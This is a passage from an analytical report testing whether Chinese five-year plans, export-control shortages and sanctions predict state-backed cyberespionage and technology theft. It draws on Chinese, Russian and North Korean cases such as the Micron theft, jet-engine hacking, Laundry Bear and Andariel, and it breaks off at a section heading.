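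### Telephone networks and two possible motives

China's 13th Five-Year Plan promoted 5G mobile networks, and Chinese hackers later broke into telephone companies. The Strategist counts these break-ins as evidence that the plan predicted espionage. But the hackers may have wanted to learn whom people were calling and what they said, rather than steal 5G technology.

Some evidence supports the 5G motive. In 2021 the security company McAfee described a campaign that lured telecommunications staff to a fake Huawei careers page. McAfee judged with moderate confidence that the hackers wanted information about 5G.

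But telephone companies mostly buy their network equipment from manufacturers such as Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. A spy who wanted to build a better 5G antenna would learn more from a manufacturer than from its customers. By 2020 Huawei was the world's largest maker of this equipment, so China's capability gap was smaller in this field than in most others on its lists. Carriers do hold many call records, and in 2019 the security company Cybereason reported that hackers, probably Chinese, had been collecting such records on particular people from carriers in several countries.

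The later campaign by the hacking group Salt Typhoon fits surveillance even better. In November 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA announced that Chinese hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about wiretaps ordered by American courts. According to Recorded Future, the group tried to exploit more than 1,000 Cisco devices linked to telecommunications providers in over 100 countries. These were only about 8% of the exposed devices, which suggests the hackers chose their targets.

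Surveillance therefore better explains the largest intrusions, while 5G may explain some of the smaller ones. CrowdStrike had allowed for surveillance in 2016, when its entry for mobile carriers mentioned mergers, relations with Chinese operators and "infrastructure targeting for espionage purposes", but not 5G.

In 2021 the security company SecAlliance predicted more attacks on telephone companies. In Electronic Specifier's *China’s 5-Year Plan and its implications for the cyber threat landscape*, its analysts expected China to use the networks for surveillance of politicians, businesspeople, dissidents and journalists. This was an excellent forecast, and SecAlliance presented it as an analysis of the 14th plan. But the reasoning, as Data Center Dynamics published it, relied on the Communist Party's fear of groups that were its enemies long before the plan. The party calls them the "Five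 Poisons", and they include Uyghur activists, supporters of Taiwanese independence and the Falun Gong religious movement.

SecAlliance also correctly predicted more attacks on finance and on widely used equipment at the edge of company networks. CrowdStrike (2025) found that Chinese activity had grown by 150%, and attacks on finance, media, manufacturing and industrial companies by as much as 300%. SecAlliance's most unusual prediction was that China would leak stolen information to shape public opinion, as Russia has done, but this has not become a common Chinese tactic.

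### Forecasts from the 15th plan

Two forecasts followed the adoption of the 15th plan in March 2026. The Strategist predicted pressure on semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, industrial software and AI infrastructure. A few days later PolySwarm, which runs a malware-scanning service, published *Capability Gaps as Targets* (2026), a typical security-company forecast. For each of six areas, it names the likely hacking groups, the countries at risk and the expected methods. It gives a time frame, 12 to 24 months, only for three general shifts in Chinese hacking, such as a move from targeting traditional companies towards targeting start-ups and universities.

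The forecast is very broad. PolySwarm names 15 countries across the six areas and expects hackers to target small suppliers, start-ups and universities as well as large companies. For AI, it names the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel, France and Germany. Neither forecast specifies what would count as a failure, but their main claims can be restated so that they could prove false. PolySwarm's predictions for the six areas have no deadline of their own, so the table uses the end of its 24-month forecast period, April 2028.

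| Forecast | A version that could prove false | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Strategist | The four named fields make up a larger share of Chinese intrusions in 2026–2030 than in 2021–2025 | Too early |
| PolySwarm, semiconductors | By April 2028, most newly attacked chip companies are suppliers and niche firms, not the large manufacturers | Too early |
| PolySwarm, AI | By April 2028, Chinese hackers break into an AI developer or computing provider in one of the six countries to get data, models or computing power | Phishing of AI policy experts, which does not count |
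| PolySwarm, infrastructure | By April 2028, investigators find new Chinese intrusions at energy, water or transport companies | American action against hacking platforms; probably a hit |
| PolySwarm, overall pattern | Most victims hold technology that China lacks | Many victims are government bodies; leans against |

A forecaster could easily claim from a headline that the AI prediction came true. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes fraudulent emails that a Chinese group sent in July 2026, but the recipients were AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms. The hackers posed as a former White House official and invited the recipients to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on export controls. They seem to have wanted to learn what the US government would do next, rather than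 to steal model weights, which policy experts don't usually have.

In August the US government seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms that it said Chinese state hackers had used against critical infrastructure. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the accusation lacked evidence. If the attacks continued after April, PolySwarm was right, but it had predicted only that an existing campaign would continue.

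Most of the other recent reports concern governments. Greig also describes a campaign that Cisco's researchers traced to 16 organisations in eight Asian countries between September 2025 and July 2026. PolySwarm had listed only two of the eight, Taiwan and India, and for chips and infrastructure, not for espionage against officials. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports suspected intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the US Department of Agriculture. New Zealand is not on PolySwarm's list either. According to ChinaTechNews' *China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat* (2026), 86 of the country's 369 most serious cyber incidents in the year to June 2026 had suspected links to foreign states. The targets included government agencies, schools and health organisations.

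These cases count against PolySwarm's general claim that Chinese hackers follow capability gaps, because an agriculture ministry or a school is unlikely to have technology that China lacks. The Strategist's forecast is about technology, so they don't contradict it.

Some evidence that seems to support the new forecasts is too old to test them. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58% of state-backed intrusions at technology companies to China and considers AI a likely high-value target, but its data end on 31 March 2026, the day The Strategist published its article. The rise in attacks on chip companies that Recorded Future found also came before the 15th plan, so if it continues, that will be only weak evidence that the new plan predicts targeting.

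Google's report on UNC6508 has the same problem. The group first broke in during September 2023, and the activity described in the report ended in November 2025, but the report didn't come out until June 2026. With the same delay of almost three years, a break-in at an AI company in April 2026 would become public in early 2029, after the April 2028 deadline.

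## Does being cut off from a technology predict theft better than a plan does?

Several of the forecasts relied on export controls and dependence on foreign suppliers as well as on the plans, so lack of access to a technology may explain the forecasts' successes better than the plans do. On this hypothesis, a state steals a technology when its leaders want it, its companies can't yet make it, and nobody will sell or license it to them. A plan is evidence of only the first of these conditions.

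Companies can be cut off from a technology even when they can buy the finished product. In 2015, Chinese companies could buy memory chips and jet engines, but not the knowledge of how to make them. If being cut off predicts theft, thefts of designs should be rare where China leads or where foreign owners share their knowledge, and more common after a seller withdraws.

### Memory chips

The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018), dates the first theft from Micron to October 2015, before China gave DRAM the 2016 priority that Demers described the theft as a way of meeting. Earlier that year, in July, Fortune (2015) reported that Micron had turned away an attempt by Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-backed chip company, to buy the whole company, because Micron believed the US committee that reviews foreign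 investments would never approve the deal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 lists integrated circuits |
| July 2015 | Micron rebuffs Unigroup's $23 billion offer; Stephen Chen, president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, resigns |
| September 2015 | Chen joins UMC |
| October 2015 | J.T. Ho, an engineer whom Chen recruited, allegedly takes Micron's process documents |
| January 2016 | UMC agrees to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua |
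| February 2016 | Chinese government bodies set up Jinhua with $5.65 billion |
| April 2016 | Kenny Wang, another engineer, leaves Micron for UMC, allegedly after downloading more than 900 files |

China's general wish for better chips came before the theft. Its state-led investment in the industry dates from 2014, according to Blaugher and colleagues. But the 2016 decision on DRAM came too late to explain what Ho took.

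The shortage narrows down the likely victim much better than the plan does. "Integrated circuits" covers hundreds of companies, but only a few manufacturers in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan knew how to make advanced DRAM, and according to the indictment they guarded the technology closely. Unigroup kept looking for a legal way to get it. Fortune (2015) reported that in November 2015 the company was discussing a joint factory with an unnamed memory maker, a deal that might have given it the intellectual property it needed.

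That still leaves several possible victims, and Micron was probably targeted because it was the easiest to access. Chen had run its factory in Taiwan and knew which engineers to hire.

Published policy may have mattered in a different way, by letting employees with access to a technology learn that somebody would pay for it. In the weeks before he resigned, Wang allegedly searched for news about Beijing's support for DRAM and UMC's work with Jinhua.

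The courts established less than the indictment alleged. UMC pleaded guilty and paid a $60 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. The company admitted that its IT staff had found Micron's files on Ho's computer, and that Chen had then approved two laptops the staff could not monitor.

In Taiwan, a court fined UMC NT$100 million in 2020 and found three employees guilty (Taipei Times, 2022). An appeal court cut the fine to NT$20 million and acquitted one of the three (TIPLO, *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron*, 2022). By then, UMC had settled with Micron (UMC, 2022). Jinhua settled in December 2023 and was acquitted two months later, when the judge found that prosecutors had failed to prove it misappropriated Micron's data (South China Morning Post, *Chinese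 chip maker cleared of spying charges*).

UMC, the only company that a US court has held responsible, is Taiwanese. It made logic chips, had not been producing DRAM, and stood to earn $400 million from Jinhua as the project progressed. China's shortage could have led to the theft without any order from Beijing, by making the technology so valuable to a contractor.

### Jet engines

The jet-engine thefts also began before Made in China 2025, the plan that people usually cite to explain them. China made large aircraft a national science project in 2006. In December 2009 the state-owned manufacturer COMAC chose a French-American engine for its C919 airliner because no Chinese engine was ready. According to the US indictment, hackers working for the Jiangsu state security bureau began breaking into aerospace companies in January 2010 and continued until May 2015, the month China issued the plan.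 The plan therefore can't have prompted the hacking, although the 2006 project might have.

Many countries, including China, have developed good military jet engines, but Blaugher and colleagues count only three companies in the world that make commercial ones. An analyst who had read the 2006 project would have worried about the whole aircraft industry, but could have concentrated on those three companies and their suppliers if they also knew about the shortage. Geography probably helped as well, because a French engine maker among the victims had an office in Suzhou, in the Jiangsu bureau's province.

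The case of Yanjun Xu, the Jiangsu officer who invited engineers to give lectures, allows a comparison between what one company supplied to China and what it withheld. His main target was GE Aviation, which sold engines to China and had set up a joint venture with a Chinese state company in 2011 that supplied the C919's avionics, the electronics for navigation and flight control. Xu wanted GE's composite fan technology, which GE did not share and no competitor had managed to copy. He received a 20-year prison sentence in 2022, while the hacking charges remain allegations.

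Theft did not end the shortage. In November 2025 China's CJ-1000A engine was still in trials and had not yet been tested on the C919 airliner. Engine makers therefore have reason to expect further attempts at theft, more than 15 years after the first.

Demers presented both cases as illustrations of theft that served Chinese policy, so they may fit the hypothesis better than less famous ones do.

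### The ten sectors

Made in China 2025 offers a broader test. Blaugher and colleagues judged how far China had met its goals and blamed some of the failures on a few foreign companies' tight control of the know-how, citing aviation, new materials and chips as examples. They split two of the plan's ten sectors in two, for a total of twelve areas. The last column of the table shows which areas match the four industries that Kao and Tadepalli named as frequent targets.

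| Area | Goals | China's position | Frequent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Missed | Supplies 16% of the chipmaking equipment it uses | Yes, the most frequent |
| Aviation | Missed | COMAC's C919 meets 7% of domestic demand | Yes |
| New materials | Unclear | Strong in carbon fibre, weak in new discoveries | Plastics, a loose match |
| Machine tools | Missed | Has about a third of its home market | No |
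| Farm machinery | Mostly missed | Foreign brands hold about 80% of the high-end market | No |
| Robotics | Mixed | Has about half of its home market | No |
| Rail | Mixed | Has the technology but exports little | No |
| Drugs and medical devices | Drugs met, devices mostly missed | Still imports most medical scanners | Pharmaceuticals |
| Electrical equipment | Mostly met | Has at least 80% of every stage of solar production | No |
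| Ships | Mostly met | Built 53% of the world's tonnage in 2024 | No |
| Space | Mostly met | Has its own space station and satellite navigation | No |
| Electric and other new-energy vehicles | Met | Has about 91% of its home market | No |

All twelve areas are in the plan, so the plan alone gives no reason to expect more theft in one than in another. Shortage predicts theft a little better. Blaugher and colleagues judged that China had broadly succeeded in the last five areas in the table, and three of the four frequently targeted industries are in the other seven. But if the four industries were in areas picked at random, at least three would be in those seven about 42% of the time (210 of the 495 possible combinations).

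A second evaluation, *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), gives a stronger result. This study for the US Chamber of Commerce found that China still depended heavily on foreign companies for biomedicine drugs, machine tools, commercial aircraft and the most advanced chips. If drugs count as a shortage, all four industries are among eight areas of shortage, which would happen by chance 14% of the time. The two evaluations differ because China can meet a goal for approving new drugs and still rely on foreign companies for many other drugs. With so few industries, neither result is strong evidence.

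Machine tools seem to be an exception, because China has a serious shortage of them but they are not among the four industries. This may be because the leading suppliers are Japanese and German, while Kao and Tadepalli studied espionage against American companies. Farm machinery is harder to explain this way because John Deere is American. But part of Deere's advantage in China is its reliability and its repair and spare-parts network, which a hacker can't download.

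Some thieves also stole technology they could have bought. In 2018, a US jury convicted the Chinese company Sinovel of stealing wind turbine technology from its American supplier, apparently to avoid paying for it. By Demers's account, the supplier lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs. China also stole some of Westinghouse's nuclear power designs, even though it had obtained others by agreement.

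In industries where China has already caught up, its hackers sometimes seek business information rather than designs. They sought details that would help win rail contracts, and they took SolarWorld's correspondence with its lawyers. A lack of technology doesn't explain either case, so the hypothesis explains the theft of designs better than it explains economic espionage in general.

Using results from 2025 also creates a problem, because an area where theft had helped China to catch up would no longer show a shortage. Blaugher and colleagues note that cyberespionage has helped China to overcome barriers in some sectors. It would be better to measure shortages as they stood in 2015, but nearly every sector had one then, so a list of those sectors would have been almost as long as the plan. Chinese companies had 18% of their home market for robots and less than 20% for several kinds of medical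 scanner.

Shortage is therefore most useful for predicting victims within a sector. No one has shown that it predicts the targeted sectors much better than a plan does.

### Buying, hiring and sharing

China has often obtained foreign technology without stealing it. It required foreign train makers to form joint ventures and transfer their technology in exchange for work on its high-speed rail network. The companies agreed because the market was so large, and the state-owned manufacturer CRRC now competes with them abroad. Chinese firms also bought foreign companies. In 2016, the appliance maker Midea acquired Germany's Kuka, one of the world's five largest robot makers.

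Such deals don't always include the most valuable knowledge. Chinese robot makers still struggle to get designs for advanced components. Boullenois and colleagues found that, in a few key areas, foreign companies under pressure to produce in China had kept their best technology elsewhere. In electric vehicles, by contrast, China backed a new technology in which foreign carmakers did not yet have a strong lead, so there was less to steal.

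Hiring can be an alternative to theft or a means of committing it. In October 2016 UMC and Jinhua held a recruitment fair in California for engineers with chip experience, which is legal in itself. By then, according to the indictment, they already had Micron's secrets from employees UMC had hired in Taiwan. Acquiring secrets through hiring is much older than China's plans. Kao and Tadepalli note that the American chemical industry caught up in the 19th century by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be another substitute for stealing AI models.

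If these methods replace theft, blocking them should increase it. In 2017 the US president stopped a Chinese-backed investor from buying the American chipmaker Lattice for $1.3 billion. Researchers could check whether companies involved in blocked deals later suffer more attempted thefts than companies whose sales went through. But partnerships can also make theft easier by giving outsiders access to a company's staff and files, so blocking them could instead reduce theft. The existing data can't show which happens, partly because Kao and Tadepalli excluded technology that companies handed over as a condition of doing business in China.

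### Chip companies after October 2022

The United States restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, and then worked with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea to limit their exports of such machines. This comes close to an experiment because China's 14th plan stayed the same while legal purchases became harder. If thefts from chip companies then rose, the plan would be a poor explanation for the rise. But the change was gradual, since the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei since 2019 and to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, since 2020.

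Taiwan has the clearest evidence of recent hacking. Between March and June 2025, three Chinese-aligned groups sent fraudulent emails to Taiwanese semiconductor companies, according to the security company Proofpoint. Techzine's *Chinese cyber espionage groups target strategic sectors* reports that the hackers disguised the emails as job vacancies or investment proposals, often sent them from university accounts they had taken over, and sought both technical and financial information. The article links the attacks to China's pursuit of technological independence and to restrictions on chip exports. But the Taiwanese security company CyCraft found that Chinese hackers had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies in 2018 and 2019, well before October 2022.

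In the Netherlands, the most obvious target is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. ASML meets all three conditions of the hypothesis, and a reader could identify it as a target without knowing anything about spies. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Industrial Espionage* reports a warning by the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, that cyber threats were "intensifying" and that ASML was Beijing's main target. He may have had secret evidence, but we can't tell from his warning how much the number of attacks had grown.

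South Korea's best-known cases concern insiders. In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. He had joined CXMT in 2016. The conviction came after the export controls, but the leak began years before them, when China could still buy most chipmaking equipment. The case supports the idea that a shortage of know-how leads to theft, but it doesn't show what effect the controls had.

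The case also illustrates the main objection to this evidence, which is that the controls may have increased detection and reporting more than theft. Governments began to treat chip companies as a security concern, and companies had more reason to look for intruders and report them. Police and courts also take years to deal with thefts, so researchers who count cases by the date of the verdict or announcement could find a rise after 2022 even if the number of thefts had stayed the same.

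The controls can also increase the count by making previously legal exports illegal. Shipping a certain machine to China might have been ordinary business in 2021 but could be a crime in 2023. Any collection of cases that includes illegal exports, as Eftimiades's does, would record the 2023 shipment as new espionage.

Detection probably doesn't explain everything. Proofpoint dated the Taiwanese emails to 2025, so they are not old attacks discovered late. Recorded Future also found that attacks on chip companies rose in 2025, and linked the rise partly to export controls. The study by Yoo and Lee (2026) supports a general link between export sanctions and online spying, but its data end in 2020. But attacks on chip companies might have increased without any controls, because Chinese hacking of all kinds was growing, by 150% in 2024 according to CrowdStrike.

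Researchers could separate these explanations by counting attempts by the date they began and comparing chip companies whose products the controls cover with those whose products China can still buy. Better detection should raise the count for both groups, while a response to the controls should raise it mainly for the companies they cover.

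## Do Russian and North Korean thefts follow sanctions and weapons plans?

China has both detailed plans and a long list of things it can't buy, so its thefts rarely show which better predicts what it steals. Russia and North Korea make the two easier to separate. Russia has lost access to a very wide range of goods since 2022, but it has no industrial plan as detailed as Made in China 2025. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, announced a short list of weapons in January 2021. Russia's thefts should therefore closely follow its shortages if shortage is the better predictor, and North Korea's should closely follow the weapons list if a published list is better.

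### What Russia can no longer buy

Western countries restricted some technology sales to Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, and many more after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have since published a list of about 50 categories of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. Integrated circuits are at the top, followed by other electronics. The list also includes bearings, optical parts and the computer-controlled machine tools that cut metal for guns and missiles. It is the closest thing to a public statement of what Russia lacks. But Russia's opponents wrote it, partly by examining the wreckage of Russian weapons, so it reflects what Russia has already bought as well as what it wants next.

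Many of these goods are neither secret nor advanced. A Dutch government briefing paper describes the Dutch components in Russian missiles and drones as cheap chips that a few manufacturers produce in huge numbers. Authorised distributors sell around 100 billion of them a year in Asia, mostly in Hong Kong and China, and dishonest middlemen divert some to Russia. A significant share of the parts recovered from weapons were counterfeit.

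Stealing the design of such a chip would do Russia little good, because it needs large numbers of finished chips right away. The thieves who took Micron's memory designs were helping to start an industry that would take years to mature. Russia is at war and has less time, so a shortage should lead it to smuggle chips more often than to steal designs.

Mäkinen, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, names defence, aerospace and microelectronics as key targets of Russian intelligence and notes that all three are under Western sanctions. Russian buyers hide behind chains of intermediaries in the EU and in countries such as China, India and Turkey. Some companies in these networks have links to Russian intelligence. Finland's exports to Central Asia have grown since the invasion, mainly in goods that Finnish firms can't legally sell to Russia.

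Russian spies also set up their own companies. In October 2022 Jan Swillens, then head of Dutch military intelligence, said that the GRU, its Russian counterpart, was using front companies to buy technology in the Netherlands. DutchNews' *Russian firms use front companies to buy Dutch tech, security service says* (2022) reports that the purchases ranged from microchips to industrial paint and rubber for military vehicle tyres. AFP reported that there were dozens of these companies and that the practice dated from the annexation of Crimea. Paint and rubber rarely appear on lists of strategic technologies, and a company that sells them would have little reason to expect a foreign intelligence service as a customer.

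Later cases follow the same pattern. In May 2025 an appeal court in The Hague sentenced a company's manager to 18 months in prison for exporting dual-use electronics to Russia, mainly through the Maldives, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*. On 15 October 2026 Sweden extradited a Russian citizen, Alexander Suvorov, to the United States, where prosecutors accuse him of supplying American microelectronics to Russia through Hong Kong. He is charged with smuggling, money laundering and breaking export control law, according to The Insider's *Sweden extradites to the U.S. a Russian national accused of supplying sanctioned* (2026).

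Shortages predict very well which goods are sought in these cases, but they are a poor guide to who will supply them, because any distributor with the right stock and careless checks will do. The manufacturer has usually been paid by then and may never learn where its chips went.

### Two Dutch cases of stolen know-how

Russia still collects know-how. In December 2020 the Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD (2020), announced that it had disrupted the work of a Russian intelligence officer with a substantial network of sources in the Dutch high-tech sector. He belonged to the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, and worked as a diplomat at the Russian embassy in The Hague. His interests included AI, semiconductors and nanotechnology, and he paid some of his sources. The Netherlands expelled him and a colleague who had helped him.

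The AIVD sent official reports to several companies and a higher-education institution, but it did not name them publicly. Secretly working for a foreign intelligence service was not in itself a crime under Dutch law at the time, so a network like this one might never appear in a count of convictions.

Either Russia's research plans or shortages caused by sanctions could explain the officer's interests. Russia published a national AI strategy in October 2019, and Carr's 2013 list of Russian research priorities included nanotechnology and information technology. The 2014 sanctions barred sales of dual-use goods to the Russian military, but Russian civilian buyers could still get most technology legally in 2020. The AIVD noted that the three technologies have both military and civilian uses, which would make them attractive to spies from almost any country.

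The network also shows that Russian technology theft didn't begin with the sanctions of 2022. Two years before the AIVD's announcement, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) attributed such theft to Russia's military modernisation and to an economy weakened by corruption, state control and the departure of talented workers. Those economic weaknesses would remain if the sanctions ended.

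The best-documented theft of know-how since the invasion involves a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chip company NXP. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced him to three years in prison. WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025) reports that between January 2023 and August 2024 he used Signal, Telegram and Google Drive to give a contact in Russia files about setting up chip production lines.

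A chip shortage would explain this case well, because a country that could no longer import chips would want instructions for a production line to make its own. But it is less clear that a spy agency sent the engineer. Prosecutors alleged that he had handed over storage devices in Moscow to contacts from the FSB, Russia's security service, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files to Russian* (2025). Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reported that the AIVD had also linked him to a Russian intelligence employee.

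The court convicted him of computer intrusion and of providing technical assistance in breach of sanctions. It acquitted him of taking payment (Associated Press, 2025) and sentenced him to a year less than prosecutors had asked for. He denied being a spy and said he had kept the files to maintain his professional knowledge. If he was telling the truth about the FSB, Russia obtained the information without asking anyone to collect it.

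This was the first Dutch prosecution for exporting technical assistance digitally. The authorities learned of the theft only because the companies noticed the unauthorised access and reported it. A sanctions lawyer told WorldECR that such cases are rare because they are extremely hard to detect, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that Russia steals little know-how.

### Nordic courts and the meaning of espionage

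Recent cases in the Nordic countries, which Mäkinen summarises, include both smuggling and traditional spying:

| Case | What Russia obtained or sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: Russian-born businessman, arrested in 2022 | Western electronics, including equipment suitable for nuclear weapons research | Acquitted of espionage in 2023; prosecutors appealed |
| Finland: head of two companies | Goods under sanctions | Suspended sentence in 2024, but the court dismissed most charges, including one over 3,500 drones; prosecutors appealed |
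| Sweden: two brothers, arrested in 2021 | Classified information, gathered while one of them worked for the Swedish security services | Life in prison for one and almost ten years for the other in 2023 |
| Norway: GRU officer with a false Brazilian identity, exposed in 2022 | Intelligence on Norway; he worked at a university on security topics | Returned to Russia in a 2024 prisoner exchange |

The Stockholm court accepted that the businessman had acquired Western technology and illegally exported it to Russia. It acquitted him of espionage because a conviction under Swedish law required that he had collected sensitive information about Sweden or the United States. A database of espionage convictions would therefore include the brothers but not the businessman, making Russia seem much less interested in technology than it is. Eftimiades's method, which counts illegal exports as espionage,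 would include all three men.

Mäkinen also describes a Russian-born researcher at a materials research institute in Germany who gave the SVR scientific information about aerospace, particularly rockets. He received a one-year suspended sentence in April 2022, less than two months after the invasion, so his spying, like that of the Dutch network, began before the current sanctions.

### Ukraine comes before technology

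Most Russian hacking seems to concern governments, armed forces and the war. Mäkinen cites a Microsoft report that found Ukraine was still the main target in 2025. In NATO countries, Russian hackers mostly attacked government bodies, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. Hosaka (2026) also calls Ukraine Putin's priority in *Constrained yet Dangerous*, a study of Russia's intelligence services in wartime.

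Recorded Future reports that one GRU-linked hacking group collected passwords in 2025 from governments, defence institutions, energy researchers and IT providers. Another, Sandworm, concentrated on energy, water and heating suppliers in Ukraine and allied countries. Recorded Future believes these groups want to be able to disrupt such services later. A heating company can therefore be a priority target even if it has no technology Russia lacks.

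A group that Dutch intelligence calls Laundry Bear seems to want both political information and technology. Dutch investigators discovered it after it stole police officers' contact details in September 2024. It also spied on makers of high-end technology that Russia struggles to obtain because of sanctions, according to The Moscow Times (2025). This is the most direct official statement that shortages influence what Russian hackers target, but the Dutch services did not say how many such companies the group had attacked. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Russian bears in cyberspace* describes the group's primary targets as governments, defence organisations, foreign ministries and defence companies.

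In July 2026 agencies from 16 countries described a later Laundry Bear campaign in the NSA's *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra Collaboration* (2026). Since at least July 2025 the group had been sending emails that exploited a flaw in Zimbra, a widely used email system. Viewing the message was enough to trigger the attack, which tried to copy the last 90 days of the victim's email, the organisation's address list and the victim's password. The victims included many defence companies and subcontractors, none of them Dutch, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian hacker group known as Laundry Bear hacks Zimbra mail servers* (2026).

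Three months of messages are more useful for learning what a defence company is making, who ordered it and when it will be ready than for copying a weapon. Copying one would take drawings and test data, which companies often keep outside their email. When the Dutch services first exposed the group, the head of military intelligence said it was looking for information about how Western governments buy and produce military equipment, according to Privacy-Web. Counting victims by industry might therefore overstate technology theft, if all these defence companies are counted as targets of it.

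The NSA and its partners thought Laundry Bear probably chose its victims by hand. The group attacked many Ukrainian users before turning to the United States and other NATO countries, because Ukraine was a priority and the hackers could test their methods there.

The GRU group Fancy Bear is a similar example. Eleven Western countries announced in 2025 that it had spent more than two years spying on defence, logistics and IT companies helping Ukraine. It also broke into cameras near the Ukrainian border to track aid shipments. A logistics company could have predicted that it would be targeted better from its delivery schedule than from a list of sanctioned goods.

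### Kim's list and Andariel's targets

North Korea's list is short enough to compare item by item with its hackers' targets. Kim presented it to a congress of the ruling Workers' Party in January 2021 as part of a five-year plan for weapons development, and state media published it.

The most detailed public account of what North Korean hackers look for is *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign to Advance Regime's Military* (FBI, 2024), a joint warning by American, South Korean and British agencies. It is about Andariel, a hacking group in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. It sorts the information Andariel sought into 18 entries covering defence, aerospace, nuclear technology and engineering.

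| Weapons on Kim's list | Closest entries in the warning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller nuclear weapons and very large warheads | Uranium processing and enrichment | Loose |
| Solid-fuel missiles and more accurate long-range missiles | Missiles and missile defence systems | Close |
| Hypersonic warheads | Missiles and missile defence systems | Loose |
| Nuclear-powered submarine | Submarines; shipbuilding and marine engineering | Close |
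| Reconnaissance satellites | Satellites, including very small ones | Close |
| Reconnaissance drones | Fighter aircraft and drones | Close |

Every weapon on the list has at least a loose counterpart in the warning. Andariel also sought information on government nuclear facilities and research institutes, which is consistent with North Korea wanting more warheads.

The match is much weaker in the other direction, because only six of the 18 entries correspond to a weapon in the table. The rest include tanks and self-propelled howitzers, ammunition vehicles, coastal warships, radar, 3D printing, and rubber and plastic moulding. Someone using Kim's list to decide which companies to warn would have included a submarine builder but missed a tank manufacturer. Some of the manufacturing methods could help to make missiles, but also many other products.

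Kim also called in general terms for military equipment that was smarter, lighter and more often unmanned. An analyst could match that remark with almost any defence company, so the test is reliable only if it is limited to the weapons named on the list.

North Korea's lack of access to foreign weapons explains more of Andariel's interests. In 2006 the UN Security Council banned the sale of seven categories of major weapons to the country: tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles. Andariel sought information on at least five of the seven, including the tanks, artillery and coastal warships missing from the table. But the embargo covers nearly every heavy weapon, so it would hardly help predict whether a tank manufacturer was more likely to be targeted than a shipbuilder.

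The thefts also began before the release of Kim's list, which is supposed to predict them. In 2017 a South Korean lawmaker said that North Korean hackers had probably taken warship plans from Daewoo Shipbuilding the previous year. Similarly, hackers were pursuing jet engines for China before China's list came out.

### Orders from the top and open servers

The FBI and its partners judged that one of Andariel's chief responsibilities is to satisfy "collection requirements" for North Korea's nuclear and defence programmes. The term recalls the formal requests of the Soviet VPK, but the agencies based their judgement on the kinds of information Andariel sought. Its choice of information therefore can't also serve as independent evidence that the group follows the leadership's priorities.

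Michael Barnhart of Mandiant gave a similar account to Breaking Defense (2024), saying that when Kim wants a missile programme, Andariel goes out to find the blueprints. This expert view of how the system works may well be right, but it doesn't link a particular theft to a particular order.

Andariel's methods suggest that chance also plays a part. The group breaks into web servers through known flaws and has attacked many organisations at once. The FBI's warning lists about 40 flaws that the group had studied, in products ranging from office security equipment to hotel software. The hackers also gather public information about their victims, so they don't leave everything to chance. But a defence supplier with an outdated server is likely to lose its files sooner than a better-protected competitor with more valuable ones. Kim's priorities may therefore influence what the hackers copy more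 than whose network they enter.

US prosecutors have charged a North Korean over Andariel's attacks on several American organisations, including NASA and two Air Force bases, according to Dark Reading's *Feds Warn of North Korean Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. NASA and the Air Force know a great deal about satellites and aircraft, but North Korean spies would find them attractive even without a weapons list to guide them.

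### Drone makers

Attacks on drone makers are better evidence that thefts follow the list, because drones are one of the few items named on it. In October 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported that North Korean hackers had used fake job offers to attack three European defence companies, starting that March. Some of the companies worked on drones, and one of the hackers' malicious files had the word "drone" in its internal name. North Korea has also displayed two drones that closely resemble the American Global Hawk and Reaper, although its engineers could have copied their shape from photographs.

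Another possible explanation, which ESET offered, is that the hackers wanted to know more about the weapons that North Korean soldiers faced while fighting for Russia. The companies made equipment that Ukraine was using at the time. The war had also shown armies how useful drones were, so a North Korean officer could have decided to target drone makers in 2025 even if Kim had never mentioned drones.

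North Korea's alliance with Russia could make the list a weaker predictor. The two countries signed a defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korea has sent Russia ammunition and troops. If Russia provides missile, satellite or submarine technology in return, North Korea will have less need to steal it. A weapon could then stay on the list while its foreign makers became less likely targets.

### Victims with money or a job to offer

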